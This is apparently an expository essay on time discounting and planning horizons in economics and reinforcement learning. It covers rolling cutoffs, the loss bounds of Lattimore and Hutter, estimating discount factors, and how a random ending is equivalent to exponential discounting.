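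Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a version of the puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about when the owner of a bottle of wine that improves forever should drink it. Discounting gives a time to drink it only if the wine improves slowly enough. With δ = 0.9, the owner should drink it once the yearly improvement falls below 11.1 percent. If the wine improves by 12 percent every year, each year's delay multiplies its discounted value by 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, so the discounter never opens the bottle either. This cannot happen in the stopping problem, where the reward never exceeds 1.

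### Why game-playing programs seldom come to harm

Programs that play chess or go, like the ones Woodford took as a model for households, have a rolling cutoff. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in them, presumably because most strategic games do not have rewards like those in the stopping problem. A chess player does not choose between a small win now and a slightly larger one next move. The opponent moves in between and may take away an advantage that the program leaves for later. The programs also have a terminal value, the score of the position at the cutoff, so they do not treat the rest of the game as worthless.

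Something like endless postponement can still occur when a program is already winning. In 1959 Samuel described this problem in a program that learned to play checkers by storing positions and their scores. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so once the program had stored these positions, every move seemed to lead to a win, even if only one was on the direct route. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for every move between the present position and the one that earned it. The program then chose a quick win over a slow one and, when losing, a slow loss over a quick one. This works much like a discount factor. Samuel reported that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked such a "sense of direction".

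Chess programs written much later have had the same trouble. *On the Road to Perfection?* describes how the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing against itself, added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. A program that is slow to finish a winning position usually still wins. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, the new output reduced the "trolling" for which Leela was known but did not seem to make it stronger.

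A simulation supports the view that the harm from a rolling cutoff depends on the rewards. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) let an agent choose at each step between a reward of 4 and a path that pays 1,000 at its sixth step and nothing before. The agent searched ten steps ahead and used discount factors from 0.1 to 1. In every run, it always took the action it had planned one step earlier. With δ = 1 the agent was in effect using a pure rolling cutoff of ten steps, yet it earned 33,000 in 200 steps, the most possible. The later steps of its plans did change, because it planned a second trip along the path only when the whole trip fell within ten steps. But the next payment of 1,000 was always within ten steps, and waiting did not increase it.

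### How much a nearly consistent rule can lose

In practice, even an exponential discounter may not be exactly consistent, because a computer rounds the weights or searches only a limited number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses. They measure the loss as the value of the best plan on date 1 minus the value of what the agent actually does, using the agent's date 1 weights for both.

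The bound depends on how much the agent's weights change from one date to the next, once they are on a common scale where an exact exponential discounter's weights would not change. The change between two successive dates is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights over the periods they share. The loss is at most the sum of these changes up to some date T, plus the most that the agent could earn from T onward, judged on date 1. If the weights change by a total of 0.001 at each step and almost all the value comes in the first 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.1, where 1 is the largest reward possible in a single step.

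Because rewards are between 0 and 1, switching between two sets of weights that differ by 0.001 in total changes one plan's advantage over another by at most 0.001. The agent can therefore give up only a small amount each time it replans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, had an additional term in its bound on the loss. The later version removes that term and constructs cases in which the loss comes very close to the bound.

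Lattimore and Hutter apply the result to a discounter who also has a rolling cutoff of N periods. Each step forward brings one new period into view, with a weight of δ^N at the first step, δ^(N+1) at the second, and so on. The loss is therefore at most δ^N/(1 − δ), the total weight that the exponential rule puts beyond the cutoff. With δ = 0.9, this is about 3.5 for a cutoff of 10, a weak guarantee because the ten periods in the plan can be worth at most 6.5. The bound falls to about 0.05 for a cutoff of 50 and about 0.0003 for a cutoff of 100. Without a discount factor, each new period has a weight of 1, so lengthening the cutoff does not reduce the bound.

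The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the agent in the stopping problem has a rolling cutoff of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. At step 1 it compares 0.5 from stopping now with a discounted 0.6 from stopping at step 2, and waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 0.667 with 0.675 and waits again, abandoning its plan. At step 3 it compares 0.75 with 0.72 and stops, taking the same 3/4 as the discounter with no cutoff.

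## The extra parameter: how many periods to count

A discounter with a rolling cutoff needs two parameters, the discount factor δ and the number of periods to count, N. Critics of finite planning horizons can object that N is an extra parameter that someone has to choose and might choose badly. This objection is fair to only some models.

### Which models have an extra parameter

| Rule | Weight w(k) | Numbers to choose |
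|---|---|---|
| Cutoff alone | 1 for k up to N − 1, then 0 | N |
| Exponential discounting alone | δ^k | δ |
| Discounting with a cutoff | δ^k for k up to N − 1, then 0 | δ and N |

A cutoff alone has one parameter, as does discounting alone. The combined rule has two and includes the others as special cases, since δ = 1 gives the plain cutoff and an unlimited N gives plain discounting. A terminal value adds more parameters.

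It also matters where the values of N and δ come from. Someone who leases a machine for ten periods can read N off the contract, but many planners have no such evidence. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) reports that papers on operators who store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive often state a planning horizon "with no justification". Similarly, researchers usually fix δ at some plausible value, such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020).

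A small change in either number can reverse a decision. In the earlier machine example, a service costs 4.5 and prevents a loss of 1 in every later period. With a rolling cutoff of 5, a service prevents four losses inside the plan, so the owner never services the machine. With a cutoff of 6, it prevents five, so the owner always does. An owner who discounts values the savings at δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 4.5 when δ is above about 0.82, so an owner with δ = 0.81 never services the machine and one with δ = 0.83 always does. Both rules produce a sudden switch because the decision is yes-or-no.

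No single conversion from δ to N works for every decision. The two parameters are interchangeable in the machine example only because the savings start at once and stay constant. Under either rule, the owner services the machine whenever the total weight on all periods exceeds 5.5. The tree, however, costs 4.5 and yields 2 per period after ten periods. It is worth planting for a discounter with δ = 0.88, whose effective horizon is about 8, but a planner would need a cutoff of at least 13 to plant it.

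### Whether a discount factor avoids the problem

Exponential discounting counts every period, but its weights shrink at a constant rate, so most of the total weight falls within a stretch of time whose length depends on δ. In the 2006 paper on general discounting, Hutter therefore calls it an illusion that discounting avoids the question of how far ahead to look. Hutter measures the stretch by the number of periods that hold half of the total weight, ln(1/2)/ln δ, which is about 6.6 for δ = 0.9 and 13.5 for δ = 0.95. By Hutter's estimate, an agent with δ = 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

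The problem had come up earlier in Hutter's (2003) *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which set out a theory of an ideal learning agent that was meant to have no adjustable parameters. The horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice left. A fixed end date seldom fits, since designers often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it performs. Discounting removes the need for an end date but introduces the time scale 1/(1 − δ), which must also be justified. A horizon that lengthens in proportion to the agent's age avoids a fixed number of periods, but the ratio of horizon to age must be justified too unless it is close to 1.

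Removing the limit can be worse than choosing one arbitrarily, because an agent that counts all future rewards equally may keep postponing them. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that values only holidays can take l days off after √l consecutive days of work. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, but if it lives forever, it never stops working.

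Hutter is right that δ sets a time scale, and the choice can matter a great deal. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 that arrives 44 periods from now is worth 0.97 today, so the decision maker would not pay 1 for it. At δ = 0.91 it is worth 1.58. Hutter adds that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. For any δ below 1, someone choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts can also get stuck on a worse one, because the discounted benefit of finding a better machine may not cover the cost of trying others.

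But choosing δ settles more than choosing N, because δ makes the decision maker's plans time consistent and gives some weight to every period, so there is no need to estimate a terminal value. The time scale δ sets is still arbitrary unless there is evidence for it. In one case Hutter gives, an agent has a known chance of surviving each period, and that chance can serve as δ, much as the length of a lease can serve as N.

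Hutter was unsure how much the horizon matters. It might make little difference if the horizon is very long, or it might be a central problem for any system that plans.

### When the cutoff stops mattering

If a planner already has a discount factor, N loses its influence as it grows. Lattimore and Hutter's bound for a planner who replans in every period shows how quickly, and the same bound is easy to derive for a planner who carries out the original plan to the end. Suppose utility in each period is between 0 and some maximum, u_max. Ignoring everything from delay N onward leaves out at most

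(δ^N + δ^(N+1) + δ^(N+2) + …)·u_max = δ^N·u_max/(1 − δ)

Call this amount B. Let P be the plan that looks best up to the cutoff, and Q the plan that is best over the whole future. The full value of Q is at most B more than its value up to the cutoff. P does at least as well as Q up to the cutoff, and its value after the cutoff cannot be negative. So over the whole future, P is worse than Q by at most B.

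With δ = 0.9 and a maximum utility of 1, the bound falls from 3.5 at a cutoff of 10 periods to below 0.1 at 44.

| δ | Effective horizon | Share of total weight beyond a cutoff of 10 | Cutoff that leaves less than 1% of total weight out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 459 |

For the larger discount factors, a cutoff of about four and a half effective horizons leaves out less than 1 percent of the total discount weight. Beyond that, N only affects the precision of the calculation, and only δ needs a justification. Theorists use the same fact in proofs. *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), for example, relies on it to extend finite-horizon results to infinite-horizon discounted problems.

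The bound fails if utility has no limit. In the machine example, unrepaired faults add up, so losses can grow indefinitely. An owner with δ = 0.9 and a rolling cutoff of 7 values the savings inside the plan at 4.2 and never services the machine. The owner loses a net 4.5 on each neglected fault, for a discounted total of 45 over all periods, far more than the bound would suggest. With a cutoff of 8, the savings inside the plan are worth 4.7, so the owner always services the machine. Every longer cutoff gives the same decision, so the planner here only needs to know that N is at least 8.

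Bean and Smith (1984), in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, proved a general result of this kind for discounted problems without an end. If the decision maker has finitely many options at each decision and costs eventually stay below some exponential curve, then the endless problem has a best strategy, and some finite version of the problem has the same first decision. This is enough for a planner who carries out only the first decision before planning again.

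The result does not guarantee that every longer plan will also give the right first decision. If two strategies are equally good, the preferred first step might keep changing as the plan gets longer. Bean and Smith therefore assume that the best strategy eventually repeats in a cycle. Under this assumption, the best strategy is unique for almost all interest rates, and a planning horizon exists, a length beyond which extending the plan no longer affects the first decision.

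A choice between two power stations shows why discounting helps. Suppose station B costs 1 less than station A in the first year, 2 more in the second, 2 less in the third, 2 more in the fourth, and so on. Without discounting, B is cheaper by 1 over any odd number of years and A is cheaper by 1 over any even number, so the choice depends on where the plan stops, however long it is. With δ = 0.9, the later differences shrink, and B is cheaper over every horizon of 29 years or more. The choice takes this long to settle because B's full discounted advantage is only about 0.05, so a planner who stops too early and picks A loses very little.

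*Optimising for the long game* illustrates the same effect with two energy options, adapting an example from Bean and Smith. At a discount rate of 0 percent, the cheaper option switches between the two indefinitely as the end year moves. At 3 percent, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.97 per year, the choice stops changing once the plan covers 17 years. At −1 percent, which gives later costs more weight than earlier ones, the switching gets worse as the horizon lengthens.

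A modeller could therefore raise the discount rate so that a shorter plan is enough, but this would change the model's objective. By the same review's calculation, a cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as €671 in 2010 at a rate of 1 percent, €142 at 5 percent and €22 at 10 percent. Higher rates often delay the adoption of low-carbon technology in these models, and some modellers prefer not to discount at all.

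Planners can sometimes justify N without any discounting. Prat and colleagues offer a test for electricity storage, where the operator plans over a rolling window and carries out only the first part of each plan. The operator solves the problem twice, once requiring the store to be as empty as possible at the end of the window and once as full as possible. Events after the window can affect the present only by changing how much energy is worth keeping at its end. So if both solutions leave the same amount in store at the end of the part to be carried out, the window is long enough, whatever happens to prices later. If no pair of solutions does so, the window is too short. In one of their illustrations, a 36-hour window is too short for an operator who commits to 24 hours at a time, because prices after hour 36 change the best schedule for the first day.

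Such a window may not exist. When the two solutions differ, the gap between them still limits how much the operator can lose. The test treats price forecasts as certain, so a window that passes may turn out badly if the forecasts are wrong.

### Letting the decision maker choose the horizon

Another way to avoid an arbitrary N is to let the model determine it. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2024) combines a discount factor with a cutoff in a model of a planner who divides resources among successive generations. The planner chooses both the number of generations and how much each consumes.

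In the simplest case there is no discounting and no growth, and the planner has 150 units to share. With N generations, each gets 150/N, so total utility is N·log(150/N). Adding a generation adds its utility but leaves less for the others. The total is highest at 55 generations, each consuming about 2.7 units. The best horizon is therefore finite even though every generation inside it counts equally.

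The best horizon is very sensitive to the other numbers in the model. With δ = 0.992, it is 59 generations if saved resources grow by 0.5 percent per generation, 96 if they grow by 1 percent, and unlimited if they grow by 1.2 percent. It also depends on the level of consumption at which a generation starts to add to the total. Log utility sets this level at 1 unit. If it were 2 units, the best horizon in the simplest case would be about 28 generations instead of 55. So using the model to choose N requires deciding which lives count as an improvement, which is no easier than choosing N directly.

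Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani (2022), in *To Plan, or Not to Plan?*, instead assume that planning takes effort, which gives households a reason to keep N short. In their model of saving for retirement, a household discounts utility inside its planning horizon and ignores all utility and income beyond it. Each period, it chooses a new horizon and loses more utility to planning the longer that horizon is. They developed the model partly because policy conclusions from fixed-horizon models tend to depend heavily on the length the modeller picks.

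Consider a household that earns 10 in each of three working periods and nothing in a fourth period of retirement, with no interest or discounting. If it plans for three periods, it consumes 10 in each, and its total utility before planning costs is 3·log 10, or about 6.9. If it includes retirement, it spreads the same income over four periods and consumes 7.5 in each, for a total of 4·log 7.5, or about 8.1. The model subtracts a planning cost of a·h in every period of a plan with a horizon of h periods, so including retirement raises the total planning cost from 9a to 16a. The household includes retirement only if a is below about 0.16.

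In the simulations, young households look about 25 years ahead on average. As they age they choose shorter horizons, so their plans don't include retirement until middle age. The average household retires with just over half the wealth it would have had if it had planned for its whole remaining life. Households with higher incomes tend to plan further ahead, which matches survey evidence.

The model still has two parameters, since the planning cost a replaces N, but the horizon can now respond to circumstances. When Cottle Hunt and colleagues introduce a public pension, households choose shorter horizons early in their working lives and longer ones near retirement, and on balance the pension makes them worse off. A model with a fixed horizon would miss this response. However, comparing horizons of different lengths again makes the zero point of utility matter. If the incomes in the example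 were in units ten times as large, so that the household earned 1 per period, a three-period plan would have a utility of 0 and a four-period plan about −1.2. The household would then never include retirement in its plan, although nothing real had changed.

### Inferring a discount factor from choices

A person's choices may not reveal δ, because they depend on utility as well. Suppose an observer sees that the machine's owner never services it. Two explanations fit this behaviour. The owner may have δ = 0.8, so that the savings are worth only 4, less than the cost of 4.5. Or the owner may have δ = 0.9 and value the savings at 9, but find each service a nuisance equivalent to a further cost of 5, which raises the total cost to 9.5.

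Abbring and Daljord explain that for any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, there are utilities that would produce the same observed choices, so researchers need a further restriction to separate δ from utility. A common idea is to look for something that changes a person's future utility but not their present utility, such as a regulation that will raise running costs later, or the expected quality of games that a console maker has yet to release. If the person's present behaviour responds, the size of the response should indicate how much they value the future.

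Abbring and Daljord show that this idea works less well than researchers had assumed, because each such restriction gives one equation in δ alone, and that equation can have several solutions. Suppose someone learns that they will gain 10 next period and lose 10 in the period after. If the news affects their choices as much as a gain of 2.1 today, then 10δ − 10δ² = 2.1, which holds for both δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7. A second piece of news with different timing can decide between them. For example, a gain of 10 next period alone would be worth 3 today if δ = 0.3 and 7 if δ = 0.7.

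In some problems, a single restriction does give a single value of δ. Examples are problems in which one option ends the decision process or resets it, as replacing a worn-out machine does. The method also depends on assumptions about the unobserved influences on people's choices. Abbring and Daljord take the distribution of these influences as known, and cite work showing that any value of δ remains possible if researchers assume almost nothing about them.

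A tariff change at a Chinese mobile-phone company gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to estimate δ. *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (Yao, Mela and colleagues, 2012) uses the company's records from September 2004 to January 2005. Customers at first paid a constant price per minute, so a call early in the month did not affect the price of a later one. Their behaviour in this period therefore showed how much they valued calls, independently of δ. In November 2004, the company offered some customers a new tariff with a monthly fee, an allowance of minutes and a charge for every minute beyond it. Under this tariff, a call early in the month used up minutes that the customer might want later.

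On average, customers used 96 percent of their allowance. Those close to using it up slowed down, which suggests that they were thinking ahead. Unused minutes expired at the end of the month, so the end date was fixed and the researchers only had to estimate δ.

Yao and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor, δ, of about 0.90, with a 95 percent interval from 0.78 to 0.97. Studies of this kind had usually assumed about 0.995. At 0.995, a customer would give up a minute now for 1 minute and 1 second at the end of the month. At 0.90, the customer would want about 1 minute and 30 seconds. When Yao and colleagues set δ to 0.995, the model fitted the data 29 percent worse, and prices based on it would have reduced the company's potential revenue gain by 76 percent.

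The estimate probably does not describe how the same customers make longer-term decisions. With a weekly factor of 0.90, utility a year away counts for only 0.4 percent as much as utility now. The figure is about 20 percent at 0.97, the top of the interval, and 77 percent at 0.995. Hardly anyone with a weekly factor of 0.90 would save for old age. Customers could also keep their old tariff, so those who switched may differ from the rest. Yao and colleagues list earlier estimates and assumed values that average 0.98 per week but vary widely. An estimate from one setting is therefore a weak basis for δ in another, and so is a conventional value that nobody has estimated.

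### Tuning the discount factor in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, note that designers working with simulated environments tend to copy the high values common in research on Atari video games. In practical applications, where data are scarce, designers often use δ = 0, so the program considers only the immediate reward.

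A designer who cares about the long run may still do better by giving the program a lower δ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can happen when the program plans with a model of its environment estimated from data. With an exact model, shortening the horizon cannot improve the plan. With an estimated model, a program that looks further ahead also relies more on the model's mistakes.

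Lefebvre and Durand divide the resulting loss into two parts. The bias is what the program would lose by planning with a lower δ even if its model were perfect. The variance is the loss due to errors in the model, and it disappears as data accumulate. With finitely many states and actions, there is a level of δ, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stays the same. For a machine like the one in the upkeep example, it would be about 0.82, since every owner with a higher δ makes the same choice. Raising δ past this point cannot reduce the bias, which is already zero, but it can still increase the variance.

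To test how this level depends on what the program can observe, they generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, then merged states so that the program could not tell some of them apart. The fewer states the program could distinguish, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. When all ten states looked the same, δ = 0 was high enough.

They also trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500. They used five values of δ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, trained ten programs for each combination, and tested each program on 100 new starting conditions. Without noise, the highest δ gave the best results. With moderate noise, a lower δ could do better. With heavy noise, the programs did not learn the task at any δ. The evidence for lower values is therefore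 limited to cases where the information is poor but still useful, and it comes from one simple task and small artificial problems.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, apply the idea to problems in which part of the environment is outside the program's control. In their example, a hospital allocates beds during a pandemic but does not control the arrival of patients, which is hard to predict. They derive an upper bound on the loss in which the error in the forecast of arrivals is multiplied by δ/(1 − δ). This factor is 99 at δ = 0.99 and 9 at δ = 0.9. However, lowering δ also increases the part of the bound that reflects bias. If the Blackwell discount factor is 0.99, that part rises from 0 at δ = 0.99 to 90 times the largest possible one-step reward at δ = 0.9. The bound shows the direction of each effect, but it is too loose for choosing δ.

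The designer in these studies uses two discount factors, one to judge the results and one for the program to plan with, which is as many parameters as a discounted model with a cutoff has. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that the best planning δ may vary with the situation and be higher where the program can forecast better. A program whose δ varied in this way could abandon its own plans, as the agent in the stopping problem does when its δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Lefebvre and Durand prove, under an assumption about how the loss varies with δ, that situations with similar long-run consequences have similar best planning δs, which would limit how much δ changes between them.

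## How a discount factor smooths the cutoff

Someone who leases a machine for ten periods counts each of those periods in full and ignores everything after them. Now suppose that the lease has no set end, but after each period there is a 10 percent chance that the leasing company takes the machine back. The customer applies the same rule, but the cutoff N is now random. The expected total is exactly the sum that an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would calculate.

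### An average of cutoffs

Let δ be the chance that the lease continues after any given period. The lease lasts exactly n periods if it continues n − 1 times and then ends, so

P(N = n) = (1 − δ)·δ^(n−1)

The period k periods from now counts only if the lease lasts at least k + 1 periods. Adding the probabilities of all those lengths gives

(1 − δ)·(δ^k + δ^(k+1) + δ^(k+2) + …) = (1 − δ)·δ^k/(1 − δ) = δ^k

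The customer therefore receives u(k), the utility of period k, with probability δ^k, so the expected total is the discounted sum u(0) + δ·u(1) + δ²·u(2) + …. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) sets out the same algebra, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) traces the result to Derman in 1970.

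| Periods from now (k) | Chance that the lease reaches this period | Chance that this period is the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.035 |

In the machine example, a service prevents a loss of 1 in every later period, so it saves n − 1 if the lease lasts n periods. The average saving over all lease lengths is 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.081 × 2 + … = 9, which is also the discounted value of the service.

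With a random cutoff, every possible length still has a drop from 1 to 0, but each drop falls on a different date and counts only in proportion to its probability. In the table, the weight at ten periods is 0.039 lower than the weight at nine, which is the chance that N is exactly 10. A benefit delayed from nine periods away to ten loses a tenth of its value instead of all of it.

Programmers use the equivalence to estimate a discounted sum without simulating an endless future. They can stop each simulation at a random time and add up the utilities without discounting, and the average over many runs converges to the discounted sum. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) proves a variant that uses the utility at a single random moment. The program draws a delay k of at least 1 with probability (1 − δ)·δ^(k−1) and records the utility at that delay. The discounted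 sum is the present utility plus δ/(1 − δ) times the average recorded utility, so for δ = 0.9 the average is multiplied by 9.

### Why one rule is enough

If a lease has the same chance δ of continuing after each period, the time it has already lasted does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. After m periods, the chance that it reaches the period k periods ahead is δ^(m+k)/δ^m = δ^k, the same as on the first day. The expected number of periods left, including the present one, is therefore always 1/(1 − δ). The next table compares this lease with two others that also last ten periods on average. One ends on a known date, and the other is equally likely to last any number of periods from 1 to 19.

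| Current period | Expected periods left, known end after period 10 | Any length from 1 to 19 equally likely | 10 percent chance of ending each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

In the last column the customer faces the same problem in every period, so the discounter needs only one policy. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) illustrates the effect of a known end date with basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. If the game instead had the same chance of ending at every moment, the player would have no known final seconds to save the shot for.

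Fox therefore considers it a mistake to say that discounted problems have an infinite horizon. On this reading, the process can run for any length of time but eventually ends with probability 1.

### Equal totals, different reach

A cutoff of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 have the same total weight because the random lease, which is renewed after each period with probability 0.9, also lasts ten periods on average. But about 65 percent of such leases end within ten periods, and the other 35 percent continue, some of them for a long time. The discounter likewise puts 35 percent of the total weight on periods after the tenth. In general, the first n periods hold a share 1 − δ^n of the total weight, which is also the chance that the lease ends by then.

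| Share of total weight | Periods needed with a cutoff of 10 | Periods needed with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 21.9 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 43.7 |

The effective horizon of 10 is longer than the half-weight delay of 6.6 periods because a few very long leases raise the average. Authors define "effective horizon" differently, so published figures may not be comparable. Hutter uses the term for the half-weight figure and calls 1/(1 − δ) the quasi-horizon. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose what share of the weight to leave out, which gives 7 whole periods if that share is a half and 22 if it is a tenth.

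The difference in reach can reverse a decision, as with the tree that bears its first fruit ten periods after planting. An owner whose tenure lasts exactly ten periods gets nothing from the tree. If the tenure lasts ten periods on average, with a constant chance of ending each period, the owner has a 35 percent chance of still being there for the first harvest, which is enough to make planting worthwhile. An owner who replaced the uncertain end date with its average would reject a good investment.

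### What the equivalence assumes

A single discount factor can represent the chance of ending only if that chance is the same in every period and does not depend on what the decision maker does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate otherwise. Suppose a machine yields 1 per period until it breaks down permanently. Careful use costs 0.2 per period and keeps the chance of a breakdown at 10 percent, while careless use raises it to 20 percent. Careful use is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 in total, and careless use is worth 1 × 5 = 5. A planner who applied δ = 0.9 to both would value careless use at 10 and choose it. The planner should instead use a separate chance of continuing for each action, or treat "broken" as a state that yields nothing and never changes.

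The same dependence matters for programs that learn by trial and error. Ribera Borrell and colleagues study tasks that end when something happens, such as a robot reaching a target, so improving the policy also changes how long each attempt lasts. A common learning method adjusts the policy in small steps, and the expected length of an attempt is a factor in the correct step size. Programs that omit this factor take steps of the wrong size, and the error changes as the policy improves. In most of their experiments, programs that included it did better than standard ones, mainly because they learned faster.

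The equivalence also requires the decision maker to care only about the average total. Suppose the choice is between 10 now and 1 in every period until the process ends. With δ = 0.9, both have an expected total of 10, but the second has a 61 percent chance of totaling less than 10 and a small chance of totaling much more. A discounter is indifferent between them. Someone who dislikes risk in total utility would take the 10, so for that person discounting is not equivalent to the random ending. Ribera Borrell and colleagues also note that the two formulations agree only in expectation, and that the consequences for computation may need more study.

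Outcomes after the end must also carry no weight. A parent who uses the yearly chance of dying to set δ gives no weight to what happens to the children after the parent's death. The decision maker must also know the chance of ending. If it is uncertain, the average weights are no longer exponential, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows and a later section explains.

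### Other distributions of the ending date

The argument works for any distribution of N if the weight on each period is the chance of reaching it. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a learning program that faces many separate episodes, such as visits to a website, whose lengths vary in a predictable way. A fixed cutoff is the case in which one length has probability 1. If all lengths from 1 to 19 are equally likely, the weights fall in a straight line: 1, 18/19, 17/19 and so on. Conversely, any weights that start at 1 and fall towards zero without ever rising correspond to some distribution of N. Exponential discounting is therefore one of many ways to smooth a cutoff.

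Mandal and colleagues require the average length to be finite, because expected totals could otherwise be infinite.

One distribution they allow gives the nth period a weight of 1/n², the same rule that makes Hutter's decision maker look further ahead with age. A new visitor then stays for 1.6 periods on average, but one who has reached the tenth period can expect 10.5 more, including the tenth. The expected time remaining grows as the visit goes on, whereas it shrinks for a lease with a known end and stays constant under exponential discounting.

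All these rules are time consistent. When the process reaches period j, the decision maker divides the weight on every later period by the chance of getting that far. This scales all the remaining weights by the same factor, so the rules pass Lattimore and Hutter's proportionality test. But the best choice may depend on how long the process has lasted, so Mandal and colleagues' program keeps a separate set of value estimates for each elapsed period, up to a point where the remaining weight is negligible. If the chance of ending is constant, one set is enough.

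### When a fixed discount factor misleads

Random endings justify discounting only if the process might actually end. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discount factors that describe the problem, such as a chance of failure, from artificial ones that a designer adds to keep a sum finite or a calculation manageable. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 10,000 that arrives 100 periods from now counts as 0.27 today. This is reasonable for the lease, which has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting that long. If the process will almost certainly still be running, a planner who uses this discount factor nearly ignores a large loss for no good reason.

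If the end date is known, a cutoff describes the problem better than a discount factor does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer a finite horizon. It adds that a finite horizon avoids a systematic tendency to favour early rewards, which it calls discounting bias. Suppose a task lasts exactly ten periods, and the decision maker can take either 1 in the first period or 1.5 in the last. If all ten periods count in full, the 1.5 is better. With δ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.58, so the decision maker takes the 1.

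A learner with a fixed δ may also settle on an inferior option, as in the earlier slot-machine problem. Suppose a familiar option pays 5 per period. A new one has a 5 percent chance of paying 10 in every period and otherwise always pays nothing, and a single trial reveals which. With δ = 0.9, staying with the familiar option is worth 50 and trying the new one is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 45 = 47.75, so the learner never tries it and never finds out whether it is better. With δ = 0.99, trying it is worth about 520 and staying is worth 500, so the learner tries it. But if the chance of success were 0.5 percent, a learner with δ = 0.99 would not try it either.

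Leike discusses a more general version, which Laurent Orseau called the "good enough effect". A learner starts with probabilities for all the environments it might be in, updates them with experience, and always does what looks best. At some point it concludes that it would lose more by exploring further than it would gain. Orseau proved that for every such learner there is an environment in which it then permanently falls short of the best policy by half of the largest possible value. To avoid this, Leike explains, a learner would have to keep exploring, for a whole effective horizon each time.

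A planner with a rolling cutoff of 10 calculates the same 50 and 47.75 in the example above and also stays with the familiar option, so the example is not an argument for a cutoff. Both planners stay because a trial brings a loss now and a benefit over a limited total weight, which is the same under both rules.

### Average reward for tasks without an end

Decision makers can avoid both a cutoff and a discount factor by maximising average utility per period over the long run, which Howard examined in 1960. In the example above, trying the new option is always right under this criterion, because one wasted trial does not affect the long-run average and success doubles it. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends the criterion particularly for tasks in which the best policy passes through the same states repeatedly, such as a delivery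 round.

Suppose one job pays 5 per period, and another pays 6 per period after 20 unpaid periods of training. Their long-run average pay is 5 and 6, so the second job is better by that measure. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the first job is worth 50 and the second only about 7. Even with δ = 0.99, the first is slightly better, at 500 against 491. The second job is worth more only if δ is above about 0.991.

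As δ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − δ approaches the long-run average. The two are equal for any δ if the process restarts instead of ending. Suppose the process has a 10 percent chance of jumping back to its starting state after each period. Each stretch between restarts lasts ten periods on average, and its expected total is the discounted sum with δ = 0.9, so the long-run average is a tenth of that sum. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this identity to turn discounted problems into average-reward problems.

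Temporary differences in reward don't affect the average. The second job would still have the higher average if its training took 1,000 periods, and two jobs that differ only in a signing bonus of 100 would tie. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of stricter criteria, due to Veinott in 1969, that break such ties. Any temporary difference between two policies counts at some stage of the series. A decision maker who maximises the average may also postpone a reward forever, as Hutter's immortal agent does.

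The long-run average may not exist. Hutter gives an example in which rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in runs that double in length each time, and the average to date keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds. In another example, each run is only one period longer than the last. The average then settles at one-half, but the discounted value, on a scale from 0 to 1, swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become long enough to fill the discounter's whole effective horizon. Hutter proves that if both measures settle, they settle at the same number, for any rewards and any discount weights that never rise and have a finite total.

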